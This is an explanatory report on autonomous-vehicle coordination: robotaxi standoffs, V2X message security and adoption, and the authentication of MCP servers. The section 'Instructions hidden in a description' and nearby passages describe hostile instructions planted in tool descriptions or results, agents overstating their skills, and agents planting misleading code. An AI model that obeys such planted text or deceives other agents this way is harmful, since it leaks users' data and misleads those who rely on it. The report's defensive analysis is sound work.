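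This fallback failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It did not publish how many cars had stopped or how long they waited.

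Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, 600 cars will be waiting after an hour, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. On an ordinary day, requests come from unrelated problems and rarely all arrive at once, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at the same time.

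In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff would have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Before Waymo explained what had happened, he also speculated that mobile networks might have failed, or that cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's explanation supports another of his suggestions, that the company had no good way to handle more requests than its staff could answer.

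Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Telling the whole fleet about a power cut once reduces the need for remote staff to answer the same question at every junction. The update covers only Waymo's fleet. If cars from different companies reach a standoff, remote staff might not resolve it either, since two people who cannot talk to each other could both tell their cars to wait.

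### Would V2X have resolved these cases?

Even if every vehicle in these incidents had carried a V2X radio, the basic safety message, which broadcasts a vehicle's position, speed and gear, would have added little in most of them. Messages for proposing and accepting manoeuvres could have done more, but work on standards for them is incomplete. The judgements in the table are based on the limited facts available for each case.

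| Case | Basic safety message | Message for agreeing on a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| **Four-way stop, 2009** | Little help, because the car could already detect the others inching forward | Only if the human drivers had received and followed it |
| **Bus, 2016** | Little help, because the software was already tracking the bus | Yes, if the bus had announced that it would not slow down |
| **Two Waymos in a narrow street** | Some, by showing a change into reverse before the car moved | Probably, although one company could arrange this without a public standard |
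| **Three Waymos, December 2025** | Might have helped to avoid the contact, but could not restart the cars afterwards | The same |
| **Three makes in Austin, October 2026** | Some, by showing that the Cybercab was about to reverse | Possibly, if all three makes supported it and could agree on an order for three cars |
| **Cybercab between two Waymos** | Little help, because the cars' positions were already obvious | Possibly, by asking the Waymo behind to back up |
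| **Power cut, December 2025** | Could help equipped cars to work out who had arrived first | Could settle the order among equipped cars |

In the power cut, the roadside units that broadcast signal timings might have lost power along with the lights. Radios in the cars would have kept working, but Waymo's cars were checking whether it was safe to proceed at all. A warning from the city that the lights had failed would have partly settled this, and V2X hazard messages can carry one.

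Even basic messages could be more useful if companies agreed on a common rule for which car goes first. In the simulations by Qi and colleagues, two cars with the same rule sometimes got different answers because each relied on its own measurements. If both used the positions they had broadcast, they would get the same answer as long as both messages arrived.

Negotiation by radio can fail as well. *A-DRIVE* (2022) proposes a protocol for freeing deadlocked cars at junctions that uses radio negotiation only after confirming that every vehicle involved is automated and connected. The paper warns that cars following cooperative protocols can still deadlock if a control system, radio or positioning system fails, or on a long single-lane stretch, where two cars may detect each other only after both have entered. One of them must then reverse, even if they agree on who goes first.

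### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published a count of how often driverless cars meet in tight spaces or get stuck. The main public record in the United States covers crashes, so it can miss standoffs without contact or damage. NHTSA's data included over 1,400 Waymo crashes from July 2021 to mid-November 2025, but Zhou notes that the data did not distinguish crashes with human-driven vehicles from those with other driverless cars.

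The number of records also overstates the number of events. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, because companies and contractors often filed several reports on one crash. They read the written descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Reading the descriptions could also identify crashes between two driverless cars, but Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

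One such crash appears in the release notes for safety data published by Waymo (2025). Its report takes up two rows in the data because it involved two Waymos. One of them was parked in a valid space, so the crash wasn't a dispute over who should go first. Minor contacts may also become harder to find, because since June 2025 federal rules have required reports only above thresholds closer to those for police reports. The bump on 6 December 2025 may fall below those thresholds.

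Calculating a standoff rate also requires a count of the encounters that passed without incident. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, though no national rule requires it, but mileage doesn't show how often two cars needed the same space. Zhou reports that Waymo was providing 450,000 paid rides a week in December 2025. If each ride included five tight encounters with another vehicle, and one encounter in a million ended in a standoff, about two standoffs would occur each week. Bystanders could film many of these even though the cars settled 99.9999% of encounters. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because people film what looks funny and miss what happens on an empty street at night.

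More videos could be the result of larger fleets rather than worse software. If two companies each double their fleets in the same area, and the cars mix at random, meetings between the two makes will roughly quadruple. Austin's fleets are growing quickly. Waymo had about 250 cars there in October 2026, while Tesla's robotaxi service passed 1,000 registered vehicles across Texas.

Simulation can uncover deadlocks before they happen on a street. *STCLocker* (2025) describes a tool that detects when several driverless cars are waiting for one another and uses near-conflicts to guide its search for more deadlocks. Because the search is deliberate, the number of deadlocks it finds, like the number of viral videos, doesn't show how often they happen in everyday traffic. A company can use such a tool on its own software, but to test how its cars interact with a competitor's, it would need the competitor's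 software or a realistic model of it.

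## Tests of false, missing and misunderstood messages

Messages could have helped in some of these standoffs, but only if they arrived, were true and meant the same thing to both cars. Researchers have tested false and lost messages using simulated traffic, real radios and live MCP servers. They have much less evidence on messages that two machines understand differently.

### What a signature proves

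To sign a message, a car combines it with a secret number called a private key and attaches the result as a signature. Receivers check the signature with the matching public key. They accept that key because it comes in a certificate, a short document in which a trusted authority vouches for it. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody used an approved device's key and that nobody has changed the message since it was signed.

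A signed message may still be false. A car with a poor satellite fix will sign a position that is several metres off, and a car with altered software will sign any position the software supplies. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) lists false positions, speeds and events, as well as outdated information, among the things an authorised sender can still transmit. The signature on a promise to wait shows whose key signed it, but not whether the car will wait.

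### How cars get their certificates

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a certificate system that an industry consortium designed, with government support, for American vehicles. Each car first receives an enrolment certificate, which works like a passport. If the car signed its everyday messages with this certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around town. The car therefore uses it only to request pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity.

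Each car gets at least 20 pseudonym certificates a week and switches between them, for example every five minutes. Supplying 300 million vehicles takes about 300 billion certificates a year. An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year. Under that design, a car would have needed more than 300,000 certificates for three years, and over 95% would have gone unused because the car was parked.

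The weekly sets save storage, but all 20 certificates are valid at once, so someone who gained control of one car's cryptographic keys could send messages as 20 different cars. This is called a Sybil attack. On the narrow street, a car might then back up to make room for a queue that did not exist.

If a car misbehaves, the system can put it on a revocation list, and other cars then ignore its messages. Listing each of the car's thousands of certificates would make the list too long. Each certificate therefore contains a "linkage value", so that one entry lets receivers recognise all of the car's later certificates without revealing those it used before it misbehaved. Two organisations supply the data for these values, so neither can track a car alone.

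Revocation protects later encounters more than the current one, because two cars at a gap have to decide within seconds. Before revocation can take effect, other cars have to notice the problem and report it, an authority has to investigate, and receivers have to obtain the new revocation list.

The designers also assumed that V2X would only warn human drivers, so they concluded that an attack on the certificate system would not make crashes more likely than without V2X. They thought the main risk was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. This conclusion does not apply to a driverless car that brakes or enters a gap because of a message, since no driver is there to ignore a false one.

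Cars from different developers may also reject each other's genuine messages. The United States and Canada have no common certificate policy, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) by 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies. If two devices get their certificates from providers that do not recognise each other, neither can trust the other's messages, even if their radios are compatible. The European Union avoids this with a central policy. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists credential management as an obstacle to full deployment.

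### False data in simulated traffic

Gaber and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of which sent false messages. They programmed 76 kinds of false or disruptive message in nine groups, including wrong speeds, replayed messages, invented vehicles and fake emergency-braking warnings. Another 150 vehicles could change speed in response to the messages they received.

All nine groups produced requests to change speed. In one sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then broadcast its new movement, and that broadcast influenced a third vehicle. The second message was accurate, so checking it could not have revealed an error.

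The simulation is good evidence that false messages can spread through traffic in this way, but it cannot show how often they would. One vehicle in five was an attacker, which is probably far more than on any real road. The simulation also ran without the simulator's normal safe-speed check while a vehicle was following commands based on messages. It left out signatures, but this matters less because an attacker with a valid certificate could have signed every false message.

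### Detecting a false message

A receiver can start with plausibility checks, which easily catch messages that report, for example, a position hundreds of miles away or a traffic light showing green in conflicting directions. *VeReMi* (2018), a public collection of simulated messages for testing such checks, tries several simple ones. One flags a sender as suspicious if it suddenly appears nearby, because real vehicles normally approach from a distance. Others compare a new message with an older one, or check that the vehicle has moved.

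Different checks caught different kinds of false position. A car that always reports the same position is easy to catch once it should have moved, but one that shifts every reported position five metres to the left is harder because its messages remain consistent with one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses both kinds of false position, along with random positions, random speeds and delayed messages, which contain correct but outdated values.

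One failed check is weak evidence of misbehaviour, since an honest car may lose its satellite signal in a tunnel. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) therefore distinguishes a plausibility check from misbehaviour detection, which looks for a pattern of failures over time. Pseudonym certificates make such patterns harder to find, because a receiver may mistake a car that has changed certificate for a new vehicle with no failed checks. Only the authorities that run the certificate system can link the old certificate to the new one.

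Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested a more elaborate deception. Their cars shared data from lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to detect objects outside their own view. One car altered its data to make an object appear or disappear for another. This worked more than 86% of the time in simulation. In tests with three real vehicles, the false data could cause hard braking and collisions. Message security did not prevent the attack, because the attacker changed the data before signing it.

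As a defence, each car also shared a map that marked every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marked an area as free and another as occupied, the system raised an alarm. It also compared the combined map with the objects each car had detected. The defence caught 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

At those rates, most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. Suppose one shared scene in a thousand contains false data. Among 100,000 scenes, the system would catch about 92 of the 100 false ones but also flag about 3,000 genuine ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false. A car that braked hard at every alarm might cause more crashes than it avoided. Slowing gently and collecting more data would be a better response.

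Attackers can also evade anomaly detection by making subtler changes to the position and orientation of objects. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes such attacks and proposes a defence that examines each object separately.

### Hidden vehicles

A receiver does not have to rely on a message if its own sensors cover the same place. On the narrow street, a car can measure whether the oncoming car has stopped. If a message reports a parked van and the lidar detects empty road there, the car can ignore the message. Checking messages against sensors is probably the best defence against false V2X data, because an attacker would have to falsify both the message and the sensor readings at the same time.

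However, checking a message against the receiver's own sensors is least useful when the message reports something those sensors cannot detect, which is also when messages add most. One example is a warning about an obscured vehicle, which 5GAA includes among the V2X uses it has considered for car safety ratings.

| Content of the message | What it adds for the receiver | When the receiver can check it |
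|---|---|---|
| **Position of a car in plain view** | Little | At once |
| **Position of a car behind a lorry** | A lot | When the car comes into view, or if another honest vehicle detects it |
| **Plan to reverse into a driveway** | A lot | When the car starts to move |
| **Time at which a light will change** | A lot | When it changes |

Other vehicles can help check some messages. The defence that Zhang and colleagues tested works if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot, which is likely on a busy road with many equipped cars but unlikely on a side street at night. However, other vehicles cannot check a plan before the sender begins to carry it out.

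A receiver could limit the danger by letting unchecked messages make it more cautious but never less. A false warning would cause a delay, while a false "all clear" would have no effect. This rule suits hazard warnings but not the narrow street, where "I will wait" is useful only if it gets the other car to go. Attackers could also exploit the rule by inventing hazards to slow other cars, much as pedestrians could exploit a car that always yields.

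### Crowded channels and lost messages

Cars in one area share a limited radio channel, so their transmissions interfere more as traffic grows. If each car sends ten messages a second, 250 cars send 2,500. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) planned track tests that could scale to more than 250 devices.

*Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance in Congested Highway Vehicular Scenarios* (Yılmaz, 2025) compares the U.S. Department of Transportation's field tests from 2021 and 2022 with a simulation. Devices sent a message every 100 milliseconds in one test, sent one every 600 milliseconds in another, and used congestion control in a third. The simulated error rates stayed within the field tests' margin of error at 600 milliseconds and with congestion control, but sometimes fell outside it at 100 milliseconds. Simulations may therefore be less reliable when cars transmit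 at the full rate of one message every 100 milliseconds. The department's *LTE-V2X Analysis* still lists a summary of its own observations as forthcoming.

Sending messages less often reduces the load on the channel but leaves receivers with older information. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 8.3 metres in 600. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (Ostendorf, Garlichs and Wolf, 2025) found a similar trade-off in simulation. When bicycles left out messages that seemed redundant, the channel became less busy, but other road users' systems detected fewer cyclists.

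An attacker can create congestion without forging anything. On a test bed with commercial radios, a flood of valid packets reduced the share of packets delivered by up to 87% and raised delays above 400 milliseconds, which badly degraded forward-collision warnings. Signatures cannot prevent this, because the receiver has to process a message before it can reject it.

The earlier calculation, in which a car loses all three copies of a message only once in a thousand attempts, assumed that each loss was independent. If a passing lorry blocks the signal for half a second, all three copies may be lost together. *LAST-V2X* (2026) includes such bursts of loss in its tests of six safety applications. It runs each scenario twice with the same decision rule, once with a car that relies on messages and once with a car that has the true information, so any difference in the outcome must come from the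 messages.

For applications that use traffic signals, *LAST-V2X* places the decision at the last point from which the car can still stop comfortably. With the paper's values for reaction time and braking, this point is about 41 metres before the stop line for a car travelling at 50 km/h. If a message about a red light is lost there, the car could run the light. Losing a message 200 metres earlier might do no harm, because later messages would replace it.

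### MCP servers without locks

Many MCP servers do not check who is connecting. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% required no authentication to use their tools, and 29% relied on a fixed key or token. The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act for them in another without sharing a password.

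Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was an internal company system that exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names and addresses.

The researchers found 325 flaws in the 119 OAuth servers they could test from start to finish, and every server had at least one. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of these servers, was in how they registered new client programs. Servers accept unknown clients so that any agent can connect, but many did too little to check a client's identity or the address where they would send the result of a login. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 are not a random sample, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected.

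In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. He also found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies searched for servers in different ways, so the higher figure does not show that security got worse. A server without OAuth may still require a key.

Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. With such rapid turnover, an agent would often have little record of a server's past conduct to judge it by.

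MCP's designers have tightened the standard several times. As Zhou and colleagues recount, the first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. In March 2025, the designers required OAuth for authentication over the web. In June they required servers to check that an access token was issued for them, so that a token for one service does not work at another. In November they began to favour clients that identify themselves through a published document, and kept open registration mainly for older software.

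A server may still leave out authentication, and developers can be slow to update their software. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 8,401 projects, found that many clients still used a connection method already retired from the standard. It classed more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned, and nobody is likely to fix their flaws.

### Instructions hidden in a description

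A false speed in a V2X message may make a car brake, but a speed field can hold only a number. MCP tool descriptions are in ordinary language, and Padilla points out that agents treat them as trusted. A hostile developer can therefore include instructions unrelated to the tool, such as an order to pass on private data. Tool results can also contain such instructions, for example if a tool retrieves a web page where somebody has planted them.

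A signature would not prevent this, because it only identifies who wrote the text. Limiting what an agent can do is a better safeguard. If an agent cannot send files outside the company, a hidden instruction to do so will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

Tools can also change after a user has approved them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry in August 2026, found that 41% of servers had published more than one version. Most of these updates are probably ordinary maintenance, but a user who approved the first version may not have read the second. An agent's software can store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the current description no longer matches it.

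An A2A agent could likewise exaggerate the skills on its agent card to attract work and any confidential data that clients send with it. Signatures on cards make it harder to impersonate a known company, but they don't show that the agent can do what its card describes. The counts above cover MCP servers, so they don't measure how common false agent cards are.

### One valid message, two meanings

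Even without deception, two machines can interpret the same valid message differently. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program produced thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. The numbers arrived intact, so checking a digital signature would not have caught the error.

A standard can prevent this kind of mistake by fixing the unit, as the basic safety message does for speed. Fixing the meaning of an intention is harder. On the narrow street, one company's software might send "waiting" to mean that the car will stay put until the other has passed. Another company's might use it to mean only that the car has stopped for now. If the second company's car sends "waiting" to the first company's, the receiving car will enter the gap and may meet the sender pulling out, even though both programs followed the message format.

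Language-model agents are more exposed to such mismatches because they mostly exchange free text. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes "semantic drift", in which the meaning of messages shifts over several rounds although no single step contains an obvious error. If a request has a 98% chance of keeping its meaning each time an agent passes it on, the chance that the meaning survives 20 such steps is about 67%.

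The evidence for drift is limited. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov rely on earlier work for it, and their own experiment measured how well teams of agents made forecasts rather than drift. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, in which Cemri and colleagues attributed 79% of failures to problems with specification and coordination. Those problems also include unclear roles and conflicting objectives, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often meaning changes along the way.

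Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers to catch misunderstandings. If an AI agent repeated a message word for word, that would confirm only that the message had arrived. A better test is for the agent to state a consequence of the message, such as "I will enter now, and you will stay in the driveway until I have passed". Agents that pass on a request can also attach the original text, so that the last agent to receive it does not have to rely on repeated summaries.

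### Deceiving by movement

Anyone trying to mislead a robotaxi by movement has to bring a vehicle or an object to the street, and can affect only the road users who detect it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on each car's bonnet, so they had to go to every car in person. A driver who pretends to push into a gap also loses time and risks a collision.

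A false radio message can reach every equipped vehicle in range, including those that cannot see the sender, and a hostile tool description can reach every agent that connects to the server, wherever the agent is. However, an authority can revoke a message sender's certificate, while a driver who bluffs in a hired car has no certificate to revoke.

The difference is smaller in software, where an action may take little more effort than sending a message. An agent that adds misleading code to a popular public project can deceive every agent that later reads it, without sending any of them a message.

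## The record of V2X adoption since 1999

Even a secure message is useless if the other car has no compatible radio. US regulators set aside frequencies for V2X in 1999, yet 27 years later few cars in the country can use them.

### From the first frequencies to a proposed mandate

In 1999 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved the 75 MHz of spectrum from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz for road traffic. It later adopted DSRC, a technology derived from Wi-Fi, for this band.

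Trials took up much of the next two decades. One that began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012 involved nearly 3,000 vehicles, and others followed in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the U.S. Department of Transportation's national plan for V2X, concludes that the trials showed the technology was feasible and had some benefits. Tampa's expressway authority estimated that warnings about pedestrians had prevented 21 potential crashes. That figure is weak evidence of how much V2X helps, because the authority ran the pilot itself and nobody can be sure which of the encounters would have ended in a crash.

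In December 2016 the road safety regulator NHTSA proposed requiring DSRC in all new cars and light trucks. It assumed a final rule in 2019, after which carmakers would have had to equip half of their new vehicles in 2021, three quarters in 2022 and all from 2023.

NHTSA based its case on two warnings, one about crossing traffic at junctions and one for drivers turning left in front of oncoming cars. USDOT reports an estimate that the warnings, once fully in use, could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year, or 13% to 18% of all reported crashes, and save 987 to 1,366 lives. Those lives would be only about 3% to 4% of the 36,640 road deaths that NHTSA estimated for 2025, a figure Chace (2026) cites in *The Need for Speed*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The crash estimate came from the agency that was proposing the rule, and it dates from before most new cars had automatic braking,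 which now prevents some of the same crashes.

NHTSA never issued the final rule. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023 because the FCC had decided to phase out DSRC.

General Motors was one of the few carmakers to adopt DSRC without a mandate. From 2017 it fitted the technology as standard to the Cadillac CTS, a luxury saloon that sold only about ten thousand a year in the United States and went out of production in 2019.

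### Two radios for one job

By then DSRC had a rival in C-V2X, which is derived from mobile phone standards but can also send a basic safety message from car to car without using a phone mast. A DSRC radio listens first and transmits when the channel seems free, as Wi-Fi does. C-V2X instead divides the channel into short time slots and narrow frequency ranges, and each radio reserves slots that recur at regular intervals. Neither type of radio can decode the other's signal, even if the message inside is identical.

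Carmakers chose different technologies. In April 2018 Toyota announced that it would fit DSRC to its American cars from 2021, and nine months later Ford announced that it would fit C-V2X from 2022. Toyota suspended its plan in April 2019, citing too little commitment from other carmakers and doubts about whether the government would preserve the band.

The doubts were justified. In December 2019 the FCC proposed opening the lower 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023). The carmakers' trade association responded by pledging to deploy at least five million V2X devices in vehicles and roadside equipment by the end of 2025. ITS Digest's *Auto Industry Commits to Deploy 5 Million V2X Radios and Devices* quotes the association's president, John Bozzella, as saying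 this was more than 50 times the number then in use. By his figures, American roads had fewer than 100,000 devices after two decades. He also said that widespread deployment would require certainty that the whole band would remain available, so the pledge was partly an argument for keeping all of it.

The FCC went ahead in November 2020, giving the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi, keeping the upper 30 MHz for road traffic and choosing C-V2X as the technology for it. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lists three of its reasons: the expected DSRC services had not materialised in 20 years, other frequencies or technologies already provided the safety features or could do so, and the extra spectrum would allow faster Wi-Fi. Existing DSRC equipment had to leave the lower 45 MHz by July 2022, according to the Utah Department of Transportation's *Practical Considerations for Deployers of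 V2X* (2021).

The FCC had chosen C-V2X before writing technical rules for it, so anyone who wanted to use it needed a waiver. The FCC granted the first 14 in April 2023 and had granted 50 by April 2024. It adopted the final rules in November 2024, and they took effect on 11 February 2025.

Those rules end DSRC on 14 December 2026. After that date, FCC staff will delete all DSRC roadside units from their owners' licences, and the radios in any surviving Cadillac CTS will have no authorised channel. There was no sign of an extension by early December. Wiley Rein's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), published by the law firm on 1 December, lists no change to the date among the FCC's deadlines. The FCC's next open meeting is on 17 December, three days after DSRC ends. The FCC can grant extensions without a meeting, however, so one remains possible.

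Choosing C-V2X may not have ended the incompatibility. The chipmaker Autotalks told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 of the standard do not work with one another. The Institute of Transportation Engineers expects Release 14 equipment to remain in use after Release 16 becomes dominant. The FCC declined to require any release because it did not want to freeze the technology. It expects the industry to ensure that all equipment is compatible. Two cars could therefore both comply with the FCC's technical limits and still be unable to exchange messages.

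### Targets for 2028 and progress in 2026

USDOT's 2024 plan set targets for three dates, without any legal requirement or dedicated funding to achieve them.

| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National Highway System (the main roads) with V2X** | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| **Junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas** | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| **All junctions nationwide** | No target | 40% | 75% |
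| **Vehicles** | 2 carmakers producing or committed to capable vehicles | 5 capable models | 20 capable models |

The targets for vehicles are very low next to the five million devices that carmakers had promised for 2025.

The *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025) gives a tentative count from May 2025 of 4,366 roadside units in operation and 6,449 planned, along with 1,465 vehicle units in operation and 1,045 planned. Much of the data was unverified, and the count probably misses some privately owned cars because the data came from public agencies' projects.

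The United States has more than 350,000 traffic signals, according to Chace. Even if every working roadside unit were at a signal, only about 1.2% of signals would have one. Equipping 40% of signals by 2031 would require more than 22,000 new units a year from 2025.

In 2026 the most visible progress was at three sites in a $60 million federal programme. Texas held a readiness demonstration in July and Utah held one in August, while Arizona's was still to come when USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) appeared. Carmakers' own vehicles took part in both, whereas most earlier projects relied on radios added later. USDOT, which funds the programme, reports that heavy rain made the traffic lights hard to see during the Texas demonstration, but the system continued to send their status to drivers.

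The three sites planned about 4,300 roadside units but only about 900 vehicle units. Utah's 215 vehicle units were for buses, snowploughs, emergency vehicles and other fleets, and all 400 of Arizona's were for fleets too. Only Texas included private cars (about 100), along with up to 100 bicycles.

It is hard to tell how close the country is to the 2028 targets. USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) reports that the department released the first prototype of a national deployment map in 2026 but was still collecting and checking the data. Chace, who heads ITS America, told senators that many successful projects never grow beyond the pilot stage, because systems are incompatible, long-term funding is lacking and agencies struggle to buy software under rules written for roads and bridges. Her association includes equipment suppliers and campaigns for more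 federal money, so she has an interest in presenting funding as the obstacle, but USDOT's counts support her description of scattered projects.

### From equipped cars to covered encounters

Radios in a tenth of all cars would cover far less than a tenth of encounters, because a message between two cars requires both to have one. Suppose that the equipped share is p and that cars mix evenly. The first car in an encounter is equipped with probability p, and so is the second, so both are equipped in

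p × p = p²

of encounters. A standoff between three cars, as in Austin, would require three radios, so the share falls to p³. With 30% of cars equipped, that is 9% of two-car encounters and 2.7% of three-car ones.

A buyer's own car is certain to have a radio, so the radio will work in a fraction p of that car's encounters, where p is the share of other vehicles that have one. If 25,000 Cadillac CTSs with radios had been on the road among 280 million other vehicles, a CTS owner would have met another CTS about once in 11,200 encounters. About one in 125 million encounters nationwide would have been between two CTSs.

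A mandate on new cars would raise p slowly. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road, so new vehicles make up about 5.5% of the fleet each year. Covering half of all encounters requires p² = 0.5, which means equipping 71% of vehicles.

How long that takes depends on which vehicles people scrap. If they scrapped only unequipped ones, p would rise by 5.5 percentage points a year. If they were equally likely to scrap any vehicle, p after t years would be 1 − e^(−0.055t), which rises more and more slowly.

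| Equipped share | Two-car encounters covered | Years, if people scrap only unequipped vehicles | Years, if they scrap vehicles at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| **30%** | 9% | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| **50%** | 25% | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| **71%** | 50% | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| **90%** | 81% | 16.3 | 41.7 |

The actual time lies between the two, probably nearer the faster one, because people mostly scrap old cars. If owners had scrapped one in seven of the vehicles sold since the mandate began, covering half of encounters would take about 15 years. People tend to drive newer cars more, which would shorten this a little, while a gradual start like the one NHTSA proposed would add about nine months.

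By the same figures, if the 2016 proposal had taken effect in 2021 as planned and sales had held steady, carmakers would have equipped about 84 million vehicles by the end of 2026, or 29% of the fleet. Both vehicles would then be equipped in just over 8% of encounters. If the safety benefit grew in proportion to that share, the two warnings would now be saving roughly 80 to 115 lives a year, compared with the 987 to 1,366 expected from a fully equipped fleet.

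### Roadside units and local clusters

Roadside units make a car's radio useful even if no other car has one. If a fraction r of junctions broadcast the state of their traffic lights, an equipped car can use the message at that fraction of junctions. A city can equip its junctions and its buses at the same time, which explains why so many American projects give priority to buses and emergency vehicles at traffic lights.

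A roadside unit with cameras or radar can do more. It can detect a car without a radio and broadcast its position, so that an encounter needs only one equipped car for somebody to receive a warning. At least one of two cars is equipped in 1 − (1 − p)² of encounters, or 2p − p². If such units watch over a fraction r of encounters, the total covered is

(1 − r) · p² + r · (2p − p²)

Placing roadside units at 20% of encounters raises coverage from 1% to 4.6% when 10% of cars are equipped, and from 9% to 17.4% when 30% are. The added coverage is one-sided, so it is enough only for warnings. On the narrow street, a roadside unit could report that an unequipped car was approaching, but it could not get that car to agree to reverse.

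Clusters also raise coverage, because equipped cars meet one another more often. If most encounters are between local cars, average coverage equals the square of the average equipped share plus the variance of that share between areas. Suppose a state's cars are split evenly between two regions, with 18% equipped in one and 2% in the other. The average is still 10%, but coverage is 1.64% instead of 1%. In an extreme case, where one town holds a tenth of the state's cars and all of them, and no others, have radios, coverage is 10%.

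According to METRO Magazine, Georgia had connected more than 1,200 junctions with traffic lights, had over 700 further sites ready for C-V2X, and planned to equip every signal on its state routes over ten years. Such a network mainly helps public fleets when few private cars are equipped to use it.

Robotaxis form a more promising cluster. If Waymo, Zoox and Tesla fitted compatible radios to all their cars in Austin, they could cover every encounter between robotaxis there, though p for the city's traffic as a whole would barely change. This would require agreement among the three companies but no mandate. The radios would not help in encounters with human drivers, who still make up nearly all of the traffic.

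### Europe and China

Volkswagen reports that it has built more than two million cars for Europe with Car2X, its name for direct V2X communication. No general mandate required it to do so. Car2X uses a Wi-Fi-based radio with a range of up to 800 metres. It is standard in the ID.7 and optional in eight other current models.

Two million cars is a small share of Europe's total, since the European Union alone has about 250 million. If all of Volkswagen's equipped cars were still on EU roads and transmitting, p would be 0.8%, and two of them would meet in about one encounter in 15,600. The real rate is likely to be lower, because the company's figure is for cars produced and the main user has to switch the system on. If only half of the cars had it switched on, the rate would be one encounter in 62,500. Coverage is probably uneven, and higher in countries where Volkswagen sells more of these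 cars.

Buyers can benefit now, mainly because public agencies have also equipped roads and vehicles. Volkswagen reports that Germany's motorway operator has fitted Car2X to more than 1,000 roadworks trailers and that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. An equipped car can receive a trailer's warning even if no other car has the technology. Volkswagen also sells enough cars to create part of the network itself, which General Motors could not do with a single slow-selling model.

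Europe also had a dispute over which radios to use. In 2019 the European Commission proposed rules that favoured the Wi-Fi-based technology, but member states' governments rejected them. Volkswagen, which had a band in which its radios could keep working, went ahead anyway. Uncertainty about which technology will win therefore does not always stop a carmaker from starting.

China chose C-V2X before the United States did, reserving 20 MHz for it, from 5.905 to 5.925 GHz, in 2018. Ford, whose American plans depended on the FCC, introduced C-V2X in cars in China in 2021. In 2024 Chinese ministries selected 20 cities or groups of cities for pilots that connect vehicles with roadside equipment and shared computing systems, and a revised Chinese car safety rating began to include V2X.

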